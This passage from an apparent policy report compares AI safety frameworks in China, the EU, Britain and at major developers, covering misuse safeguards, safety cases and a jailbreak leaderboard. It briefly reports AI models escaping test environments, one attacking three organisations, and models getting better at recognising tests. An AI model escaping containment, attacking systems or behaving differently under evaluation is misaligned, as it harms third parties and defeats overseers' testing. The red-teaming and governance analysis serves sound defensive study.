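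The framework is not legally binding. Wen calls it a yardstick regulators can use to assess companies, and adds that following it may win customers' trust. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described the first version as a toolbox that drew on a wide range of industry opinion. Revising the framework yearly lets the regulator respond to new AI capabilities faster than a legislature could.

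The framework takes practical effect through the standards that TC260 writes as its regular work. In January 2025 the committee published a plan of the standards needed to implement version 1.0. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists TC260's priorities for 2026, which include grading AI applications, agent safety, and guardrails (the safeguards around a model). Companies can therefore read the framework to see roughly what later standards will require of them.

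Officials describe three tiers of inspection. A company assesses itself, a third party verifies the result, and the regulator reviews it and makes spot checks. The tests are supposed to change with the technology and continue after launch. At least on paper, this is more outside scrutiny than the American agreements provide for.

Much of the testing does not exist yet. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's technical centre, told state media that China urgently needs regular professional tests for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. Without guardrail tests, an inspector can confirm that a company has a filter but not that it works. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the authorities had started to build a benchmark for large models to address risks including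 data leaks and hallucinations. If the company, the third party and the regulator all use the same benchmark, all three checks will miss the problems it fails to detect.

It is also uncertain how much of this attention will go to dangerous misuse. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* explains that China's earlier rules on generative AI dealt mainly with content, algorithms and data protection. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a conference in Shanghai, found that the authorities were still concerned mainly with information security and politically sensitive content, and that the leading laboratories tended to treat safety as a matter of compliance. Several people at the conference said American limits on computing power had left laboratories with less of it for testing, though the laboratories have an interest in that explanation.

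Concordia AI reported in September, however, that the regulator had flagged the risks of combining AI with biology. A service that already screens its answers for banned content has much of the infrastructure that a misuse classifier needs, though it would have to train the classifier on very different examples.

### The delayed weights of GLM-5.3

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the Chinese company Zhipu, also called Z.ai, launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but withheld its weights because of the cybersecurity risk. Zhipu usually lets anyone download its models. NIST's draft guidance suggests this kind of staged release, with a hosted service before the weights, but no binding rule required Zhipu to do this.

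The company had grounds for caution. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reports the company's claim that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cyber security benchmark. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) rates its hacking slightly below that of American models. GLM-5.3 was further behind in other fields. It answered 42.3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test across many disciplines, fewer than some older American models. Anyone judging its hacking skill by its general knowledge would have underestimated it.

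Zhipu presents the model as useful to defenders. On the day of Axios's report, it disclosed on a new website that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. A delay gives defenders time to patch, but attackers are already using AI. In the same week, security researchers reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

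If Zhipu publishes the weights on a fixed date, attackers can use the model to rediscover the same flaws in systems that customers have been slow to patch. Tying the release to the share of serious flaws that users have fixed would be better. Even then, a criminal with the weights could search for flaws that Zhipu never looked for, and no provider would be monitoring that use.

The choice affects other developers too. Once people can download a model with skills like those of Mythos 5, an applicant whom Anthropic turns down can use that model instead. A Chinese company that delays releasing such a model therefore preserves some of the value of Anthropic's safeguards.

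### Monitoring of safeguards

Concordia AI, which helped to write the Shanghai framework, also runs a platform that tracks the risks of models from 15 leading developers in China and abroad. The platform covers cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a summary of an earlier round of this monitoring, says it is needed because developers' published assessments follow no common standard and nobody verifies them independently, while one-off tests by outsiders do not show change over time. That round found that risks had risen sharply within a year in all four fields.

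In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The two reports seem to conflict, but a new version of the platform came out in July, so a change in the measurements may account for part of the rise.

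Both findings can also be true. Suppose an index multiplies a model's dangerous ability by the share of harmful requests it helps with. With invented numbers, if ability rises from 10 to 40 while that share falls from 60% to 40%, the index rises from 6 to 16 even though the safeguards have improved. If the model is downloadable, an attacker can strip out the refusals, which brings the share close to 100% and the index close to 40. Many Chinese models are open, so better refusals protect less in them than in hosted models.

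Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes another Chinese evaluation, in which a major state-linked think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against cyber misuse. At least one more developer has acted since then. In October, Concordia AI reported that the Beijing company Moonshot had introduced curbs on cyber offence for its Kimi model family.

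## Britain, the European Union and the developers' own frameworks

A government can also require developers to have a safety framework but leave most of its contents to them. The government decides which companies need a framework and roughly what it should cover. Each company decides which AI abilities count as dangerous, which safeguards to use and how much risk to accept. Britain outlined this approach in 2023, twenty companies have promised to follow it since 2024, and the European Union has written it into law.

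### A British list of practices

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) came out five days before an international summit on AI safety in Britain. Ministers had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies for the summit, and officials wrote the document to help readers judge those policies. Leading companies had already committed to six of its nine processes that July, including red-teaming and protecting model weights. Officials suggested two others, on preventing misuse and on checking training data. The remaining process, responsible capability scaling, links the others.

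Under capability scaling, a company assesses a model's risks before training it and again before releasing it. It sets risk thresholds in advance and commits to specific mitigations for each one. Once those mitigations are in place, it assesses the remaining risk. It also prepares to pause development or deployment if a model reaches a threshold before the mitigations are ready.

Officials wanted companies to define thresholds through specific, testable observations, so that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. A commitment not to release a model that "significantly" increases the risk of cyber attacks is too vague, because the word could mean almost anything. Officials conceded that no set of tests would detect every risk reliably, and advised companies to consider expert forecasts and unexpected findings too. They also suggested lower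 buffer thresholds that trigger action early, similar to the yellow lines in the Shanghai framework.

Officials wanted companies to consult outsiders on the thresholds, because much of the risk falls on people who have no say in the companies' decisions. A company would tell the government when a model reached a threshold, and again before release, once it had assessed the residual risk.

The government wrote that it was not requiring any combination of these practices, that some might prove infeasible or undesirable, and that companies were best placed to decide which applied to them.

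### The promises made in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies publicly committed to the central part of this list. They agreed to define the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how they would stay below them, and publish the result. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations could not keep its risk below the threshold. However, each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could penalise a company that broke its commitments.

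Some developers never published a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) named six signatories without one, including the French developer Mistral AI and China's Zhipu. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed and had no published framework either. Zhipu later withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability, so a company can act cautiously without a published framework. But outsiders then have little basis for predicting whether it will do so again.

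### The safety and security chapter of the EU code

The EU made parts of the Seoul promise a legal duty. Its AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Article 55 requires the providers of these models to test them, reduce their systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The duties apply to any provider that offers such a model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies.

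The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice sets out one way to meet these duties. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only this chapter, but the Act binds both companies.

A signatory starts by writing a framework that covers at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines tiers of risk for each. The text METR quotes requires companies to make these tiers measurable and define them in terms of a model's capabilities. It also requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so companies have to think about a more dangerous model before they build one.

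The code lists examples of safety mitigations:

- filtering the training data;
- monitoring and filtering prompts and answers;
- training the model to refuse certain requests;
- staging access, for instance by starting with vetted users or delaying the release of weights;
- giving other organisations tools to reduce the risk;
- newer techniques, such as quantitative safety guarantees, safeguards for networks of agents and ways to make a model's reasoning visible.

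A signatory can choose among these or use others, but its safeguards must be robust enough for the way it releases the model, including against adversarial pressure such as jailbreaks or attempts to fine-tune the safeguards away. Refusal training might therefore be an acceptable part of the protection on a hosted service but add little protection to a model with downloadable weights.

The code sets no numerical threshold for "robust enough", so a company could not tell from it whether, for example, the test results of Anthropic's 2026 classifiers would be sufficient.

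Before release, the signatory must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. If it is not, the company must act, for example by strengthening the safeguards, restricting the model or keeping it off the market. The company must also send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In the report, it describes its tests and mitigations, explains why it considers the risk acceptable and identifies conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, although a company acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later.

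A model report is close to a safety case, and it goes to the AI Office, which can question it. But the company does not need the office to approve the report before releasing the model, and the public may see only a summary.

These duties are separate from the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed. Those rules cover particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the high-risk rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. A company that builds a medical device around a frontier model may thus have until 2028 to meet the high-risk rules, while the model's developer already has duties under Article 55.

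### Enforcement in late 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. California's law, by comparison, allows up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

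The EU has few people to use these powers. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. The lawyer Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, infers from these requests that the office now expects companies to have their documentation ready and to have signed the code or be complying in another way.

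The first serious cases concern models that escaped from tests. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 11 September, a spokesman said the European Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

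The Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes its requests for further details, including how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Bloomberg reported in early December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

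The AI Act's exemption for research would complicate a case, because both incidents happened during testing. The Commission might argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such research. Either way, these cases would not settle whether a released model's safeguards against misuse are robust enough. No publicly known case has tested that requirement.

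Three civil society groups warn in an open letter, which Uuk also describes, that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They therefore want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. With 36 evaluators for all the models on the market, the AI Office could probably check only a few of those claims in depth.

### Google's framework

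Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of a policy that Google DeepMind first wrote, uses two kinds of capability threshold. A model at a critical capability level could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if Google took no measures to reduce that risk. In cyber security, a model reaches this level if it could give attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels for significant but less than severe harm. The only tracked level for misuse covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, so hacking capabilities that could cause significant but not severe harm would not reach either kind of threshold.

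Google sets alert thresholds below the critical level, meant to warn that a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google analyses the risk and draws up a response plan.

Once a model reaches a tracked or critical level for misuse, Google develops safeguards and tests them, repeating the process as needed. The safeguards may include refusal training, monitoring, action against accounts, finding and fixing jailbreaks, identity checks and bug bounties. Google then assesses the residual risk, and can take five factors into account:

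1. how well the mitigations work, for example against jailbreaks;
2. how likely and how serious misuse would be, including misuse after the model improves or someone gets around the safeguards;
3. how widely Google will release the model;
4. what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them;
5. how often similar misuse has happened and how much harm it caused.

Google adds a safety case when a model reaches a critical level. An internal governance body must find the residual risk acceptable before the model goes to outside users, and Google may revise the assessment after release if incidents provide new information.

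The fourth factor can weaken protection across the industry. Suppose a rival releases, with poor safeguards, a model that can write exploits for hospital software. Google could then reasonably conclude that its own equally capable model adds little risk, and release it with weaker safeguards than it would otherwise need. The next developer could cite both models, so the risk to hospitals would accumulate even if each decision were sound on its own. Google acknowledges a related problem, writing that some mitigations have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

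For misuse, the condition on release covers only outside users. Google may keep developing the model and using it internally if the weights are secure enough, because it considers background checks and access restrictions adequate to prevent misuse by its own staff. It can also give a model to a few trusted testers without the full capability assessment if the governance body accepts the risk. This allows testing to begin early, but a dishonest tester would have access to a model whose abilities Google had not fully measured.

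### Anthropic, OpenAI and G42

METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied from May 2025. It required stronger safeguards once a model reached the policy's threshold for weapons assistance. Anthropic had to model the threats, build layered defences, test them with red-teamers, monitor use and fix weaknesses quickly. If it could not put the required safeguards in place, it had to either find interim measures that gave the same assurance or restrict the model, for instance by withdrawing it.

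Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3 in February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and drops the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. The halting condition is therefore weaker, though arguably more honest if the company had come to doubt that it would stop while its rivals continued.

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model reaches Critical if it poses a qualitatively new threat, for example by helping an expert create a highly dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development too, whether or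 not it plans to release the model. Its measures against malicious users include refusal training, monitoring and restricting some abilities to trusted users. OpenAI also reserves the right to lower its requirements if a rival releases a High-capability model without comparable safeguards, so its commitment to halt, like Google's, depends partly on its least careful competitor.

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has a more graded scheme, with four levels of deployment protection. It monitors its models for two dangerous abilities, help with biological threats and offensive hacking, and assigns each model a level. The first level consists of basic measures for models with little hazardous ability. The second should prevent a determined user from reliably obtaining weapons advice through jailbreaks. The third should resist sophisticated attempts, and the fourth should resist state-backed attackers.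 A separate scale covers security for the model weights.

These levels describe the attacker the safeguards must withstand, much as a design basis threat does for a nuclear site. This makes them more informative than a list of filters. To measure whether a model has reached a level, a tester still needs to know how many attempts the attacker gets and what "reliably" means.

| Framework | Trigger | Main measures at deployment | Condition for halting |
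|---|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1 | Tracked or critical capability level | Refusal training, monitoring, account action, identity checks; safety case at a critical level | No release to outside users until a governance body accepts the residual risk |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced in February 2026) | Capability threshold for weapons assistance | Layered defences, red-teaming, monitoring, rapid repair | Restrict or withdraw the model if neither the required safeguards nor equivalent interim measures are in place |
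| OpenAI, version 2 | High or Critical capability | Refusal training, monitoring, trusted access | No deployment at High without sufficient safeguards; no further development at Critical until OpenAI has defined adequate ones |
| G42 | Threshold in biology or hacking | Four levels of protection against increasingly capable attackers | Restrict deployment if protection is too low; pause development if security is too low |

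### How common the promises are and how firm

METR counted how many of the twelve company policies contained each of nine elements in December 2025.

| Element | Policies that contain it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment mitigations | 12 | None |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Plans to update the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
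| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Only the Canadian developer Cohere had no halting condition of either kind, while six companies had both. The gap in the last row affects the rest of a policy, because a company that underestimates a model's abilities may never recognise that the model has reached the company's threshold.

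METR recorded whether a policy contained each element, while Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored how fully each company had committed to each practice. They used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight. A company got 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the practice and 100% if the framework committed to it in exemplary detail. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

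| Group | What the researchers looked for | Median score | Best company | Best score on every criterion combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks, ways to find new ones, models of how harm occurs | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | A stated risk tolerance, measurable thresholds, required performance of mitigations | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Mitigations chosen in advance, evidence that they work, monitoring | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
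| Risk governance | Clear responsibility, internal challenge, audits, transparency | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

Overall, Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies say little about how well their deployment mitigations must work. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. The British officials had asked for thresholds that different observers would agree on, and words such as "severe" and "acceptable" do not meet that standard.

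The scores reflect what companies have promised better than how safe they are. A company with strong internal practices and a vague document would score badly. xAI illustrates the opposite problem. It had promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model and its tests). An earlier draft of the framework set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests. xAI left those thresholds out of the final version, which it published a month after the model.

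The researchers also had to use their own judgement, and other assessments rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The scores for Anthropic and Google are for framework versions that both companies have since replaced.

### Anthropic's hold on new releases

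On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. This was an unusually direct example of a decision to halt release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

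The hold on releases, which ends when Anthropic considers its classifiers good enough, is separate from the delay in Johnson's headline. Amodei announced that delay in the same essay, saying Anthropic would put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no specific incident prompted the delay.

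The hold shows that a deployment safeguard can stop a launch at a company with strong commercial reasons to go ahead. Anthropic had gone public only eleven days before the announcement. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose on the news. Investors did not immediately punish the company for its caution, as other developers might have feared they would, although a share price does not measure the revenue lost to delayed launches.

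Anthropic's hold on general release is much weaker evidence that a written halting condition works. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's recent steps as voluntary moves towards possible future legislation. Anthropic chose the standard, judged that its classifiers fell short and will decide when they meet it. Amodei gives no miss rate that the classifiers must reach, so outsiders will not be able to tell whether the hold ended because the safeguards improved or because the company became impatient. The announcement also covers only general release, so Anthropic could still offer vetted access, as it already does with Mythos.

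A harder test would come if a competitor were about to overtake Anthropic. Amodei argues that a leading company can get others to adopt better practices, but admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested Anthropic would not stand by alone while competitors overtook it. On that view, how long Anthropic can hold back a model depends partly on companies that have not promised to hold back theirs.

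### Who should set the standard

Critics object that developers are writing the standard others will judge them by. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A company with a valuable model ready to sell has an interest in finding the remaining risk acceptable. It can also rewrite its framework before the next model crosses a threshold. A law does not remove this problem if it mainly requires companies to follow thresholds they chose themselves.

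The usual reply is that detailed rules would soon be out of date. The British government gave this reason for a flexible approach in 2023, when it described safety practices as still evolving. A law requiring Anthropic's 2025 classifier design, for example, would have held developers to a method the company replaced within about a year. Companies also know things about their models that a regulator with a few dozen evaluators does not.

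The reply is convincing for filter design, but much less so for how a company makes decisions. Stelling and colleagues found the widest gap between typical and best practice in governance, where the median score was 20% and a company that matched its best peer on every criterion would score 75%. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. A new kind of jailbreak would not make these roles obsolete, and banks and airlines have had them for decades.

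A regulator could also demand results without prescribing methods. It could require a company to state in advance what miss rate its classifiers must achieve and against which attackers, then have someone outside the company measure it. The company could still replace a classifier with a probe or a method not yet invented. Amodei has moved partway towards this position. Ortutay reports that he wants mandatory testing by government agencies or testers they license, and a power to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Under such a law, Anthropic would need an outside tester's results before it could end a hold like the one it imposed on itself in November.

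## The frameworks measured against engineering practice

The American, Chinese and European documents come closest to engineering practice on testing and outside inspection, and fall furthest short on independence. The table compares them on the six criteria drawn earlier from nuclear safety, chemical engineering and physical protection. The American column covers NIST's draft guidance and the government's testing agreements. The Chinese column covers TC260's framework and the Shanghai proposal, and the European column covers the AI Act and its code of practice.

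| Criterion | Nuclear practice | Chemical practice | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct functions | Five levels, each with its own objective | A layer must detect, decide and act | Six groups of mitigations; no rule for what counts as one layer | Separate duties for developers, deployers, operators and users; no rule for what counts as one layer | Example mitigations, from which the company chooses |
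| Independence | Expected between levels; extra margins where it is impossible | No credit for a layer that shares an essential part, unless detailed analysis supports it | Not required | Not required, though TC260 warns about defences that all rely on known patterns | Not required |
| Measured performance | Failure rates from operating records | A justified failure rate for each layer | Evidence before relying on a safeguard; no maximum miss rate | Zones reflect dangerous ability more than the strength of safeguards | Safeguards must withstand jailbreaks; no numerical standard |
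| Periodic testing | Regular tests and emergency exercises | Regular checks that each layer works as designed | Periodic tests of monitoring; drills suggested | Tests should continue after launch, but many do not exist yet | Monitoring after release |
| Outside inspection | The regulator makes its own assessment and inspects the plant | Layers must be auditable; companies submit studies to the regulator | Voluntary government testing, with no duty to publish results | Third-party verification, then review and spot checks by the regulator | The AI Office can question a report, evaluate a model and impose fines |
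| A final layer that limits harm | Emergency plans off site | Emergency measures that fit the particular harm | Incident plans; work on DNA screening and software patches | Early warning and emergency response | Incident reports; recall of a model in extreme cases |

Britain has no column because its 2023 list of practices imposes no requirements. The UK AI Security Institute has since published principles for evaluating safeguards, which partly fill the gap in the third row.

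### The largest gaps

None of the three sets of documents requires a developer to show that its layers fail for different reasons. A developer could therefore follow every document in the table and still let through ten times as many misuse attempts as it expects, as in the earlier beta-factor example. It could reduce the problem with modest effort by listing what its safeguards have in common, such as a base model or a set of training examples, and having testers attack all the safeguards together.

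The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the largest American developers had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. Without a threshold, an inspector cannot use test results to fail a safeguard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review led from the University of Oxford, points out that the American aviation regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI developers set their own limits, and the review adds that they often leave out the safety margin the EU code requires.

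Outside inspection may be weaker in practice than it looks in the table. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the "external" assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes veto publication. Proposed remedies include pooled funding, having a regulator assign auditors from a list in rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings. China's three tiers and the EU's powers of investigation make a regulator less dependent on the company's account, but only if the regulator has enough skilled staff to use them.

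The final layer also covers less than its nuclear equivalent. A nuclear emergency plan assigns jobs to people outside the plant, while the AI documents mostly describe what the developer does after an incident. During an attack on a hospital's network, working backups would help the hospital more than the developer's incident report. The EU requires companies to report serious incidents, but most reporting elsewhere is voluntary. Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any visible corrective action.

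### Britain's principles for evaluating safeguards

To show that safeguards are enough, a developer first has to say what they are for. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* summarises a process with five steps:

1. **State the requirement.** The developer turns a rule for users, such as a ban on cyber attacks, into a requirement that the safeguards prevent them. It also names the attackers it has in mind and its assumptions.
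2. **Describe the safeguards.** Some stop a person with access from getting harmful help, and others keep attackers from getting access at all. Maintenance safeguards keep both kinds effective over time.
3. **Collect evidence.** This can come from red-teaming, tests on existing sets of prompts or automated attacks. Outsiders should either gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
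4. **Plan regular reassessment.** New jailbreaks can weaken a safeguard that passed its tests at release.
5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.** The developer writes down its justification, shares it with outsiders for criticism and may publish a redacted version.

The first step resembles a design basis threat, since it gives testers a specific attacker to imitate. The process covers measured performance, periodic testing and outside inspection more directly than the frameworks in the table do. The institute developed the process after testing several companies' safeguards, and supplies a template of questions for developers to answer.

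Like the frameworks, the principles let the developer set the pass mark. They accept evidence about either the whole set of safeguards or individual ones, so a developer that tested only individual safeguards could miss a single cause that would make several fail together. The principles don't cover security against theft of the weights, which needs a separate assessment.

### A safety case for misuse

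Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, apply the five steps to an imaginary developer. Without safeguards, the developer's model could give meaningful help with a large-scale harm, so the developer has to show that the safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold rather than argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

In the threat model, the attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Experts choose the most plausible route to the harm and write a representative set of requests the novice would make. They must also judge that the AI model cannot push the risk past the threshold by any other route, including by helping someone more skilled.

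**Red-team effort.** The developer pays testers to get the model to answer requests that its safeguards are meant to block. The testers have at least a novice's resources, earn large rewards for success and own no shares in the company. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. The main result is a curve for each tester showing how many requests they have fulfilled over time.

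Banning testers' accounts would interrupt the exercise, so the system tells them when it would have banned them and adds an estimated delay to their recorded effort. To estimate the delay, a second team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open another account. Experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the testers cannot use. For example, if a tester worked for 10 hours and would have lost four accounts, and each replacement took 5 hours, the recorded effort would be 30 hours.

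The developer then converts this delay into risk. If $a$ is the number of attempts a year and $D$ the damage from a successful one, the expected annual damage is

$$
R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt
$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success for a novice who spends time $t$, and $f(t)$ describes how much time novices are willing to spend. The safeguards change only $p$. Suppose a novice using the unprotected model makes $Q$ requests a day, and evading the safeguards for $r$ requests takes a further $E(r)$ days. Then

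$$
p_{\text{safeguarded}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{unprotected}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)
$$

Novices make the same progress but take longer, and some will lose patience before they succeed. The model's marginal risk is $R$ with the safeguarded model minus $R$ with no model.

The table gives an invented example with 20 attempts a year. The percentages are chances of success.

| Time the novice will spend | Share of novices | No model | Unprotected model | One day of evasion per working day | Three days of evasion per working day |
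|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 90 days | 40% | 0.5% | 4% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 360 days | 10% | 3% | 10% | 7% | 4% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

The unprotected model adds 0.52 successful attacks a year. The weaker safeguards reduce that to 0.22 and the stronger ones to 0.02. With the stronger safeguards, two-thirds of the remaining successes come from the 10% of novices who will spend a year on the project. An estimate of residual risk therefore depends heavily on the number of very patient attackers, which red-teaming cannot measure.

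Red-teaming continues after release, and the developer promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month if it expects the risk to exceed the threshold. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, but they test it by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes every safeguard useless. In their example, a month is short enough because novices still need time to finish their projects, so the risk takes three months to cross the threshold. Anthropic's Fable 5 returned with a new classifier 19 days after the US government forced its withdrawal, which suggests that a developer can sometimes repair a known weakness within a month.

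A month is too long if a jailbreak lets someone do serious damage in a few days, as it might for a criminal who needs one working exploit for hospital software. Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle such fast threats, so their method suits long biological projects better than many cyber attacks.

**Residual risk.** Finally, the developer argues that the risk forecast for the next month is below the threshold, and that it can act before the risk reaches it. This depends on every supporting claim being true, including that the test requests are representative, the testers are at least as capable as the attackers, and the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Clymer and colleagues based the last claim partly on models in 2025 being unable to deceive testers reliably. Models have since become better at recognising tests, so a developer would now need new evidence.

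This approach deals with whether safeguards fail independently better than any framework in the table. Testers attack most of the safeguards together, so the results include any jailbreak they find that defeats the refusals and both classifiers, and nobody has to multiply separate miss rates. Bans are the main exception, because a different team measures them and the developer adds the delay they cause afterwards. The developer has to check that attackers cannot avoid that delay, for instance by finding a jailbreak on one provider's service and using it on another.

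The final number is much less certain than the formula makes it look, because experts have to estimate how many people will make an attempt, how long they will persist and how much damage they would do. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Pessimistic estimates would provide a margin of safety, but overly pessimistic ones would cause repeated false alarms that burden companies.

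### FAR.AI's minimal standard

Outsiders seldom see a developer's full safety case, but they can attack its public model. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published the results of such attacks in July 2026, together with a minimal standard. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) defines the standard by outcome, requiring a developer's safeguards to prevent common jailbreaks, and easily found combinations of them, from reliably producing practical help with cyber attacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

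The standard requires only defences that other developers have described publicly and already use. A developer that fails it therefore lacks protections that its competitors have, but a model that passes may still be insecure.

The team assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from a collection of 67 mostly public techniques, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The team tested all 1,500 on models from four companies, using 360 harmful requests divided equally among five domains. Tests on small samples eliminated most of the jailbreaks. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one domain.

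| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

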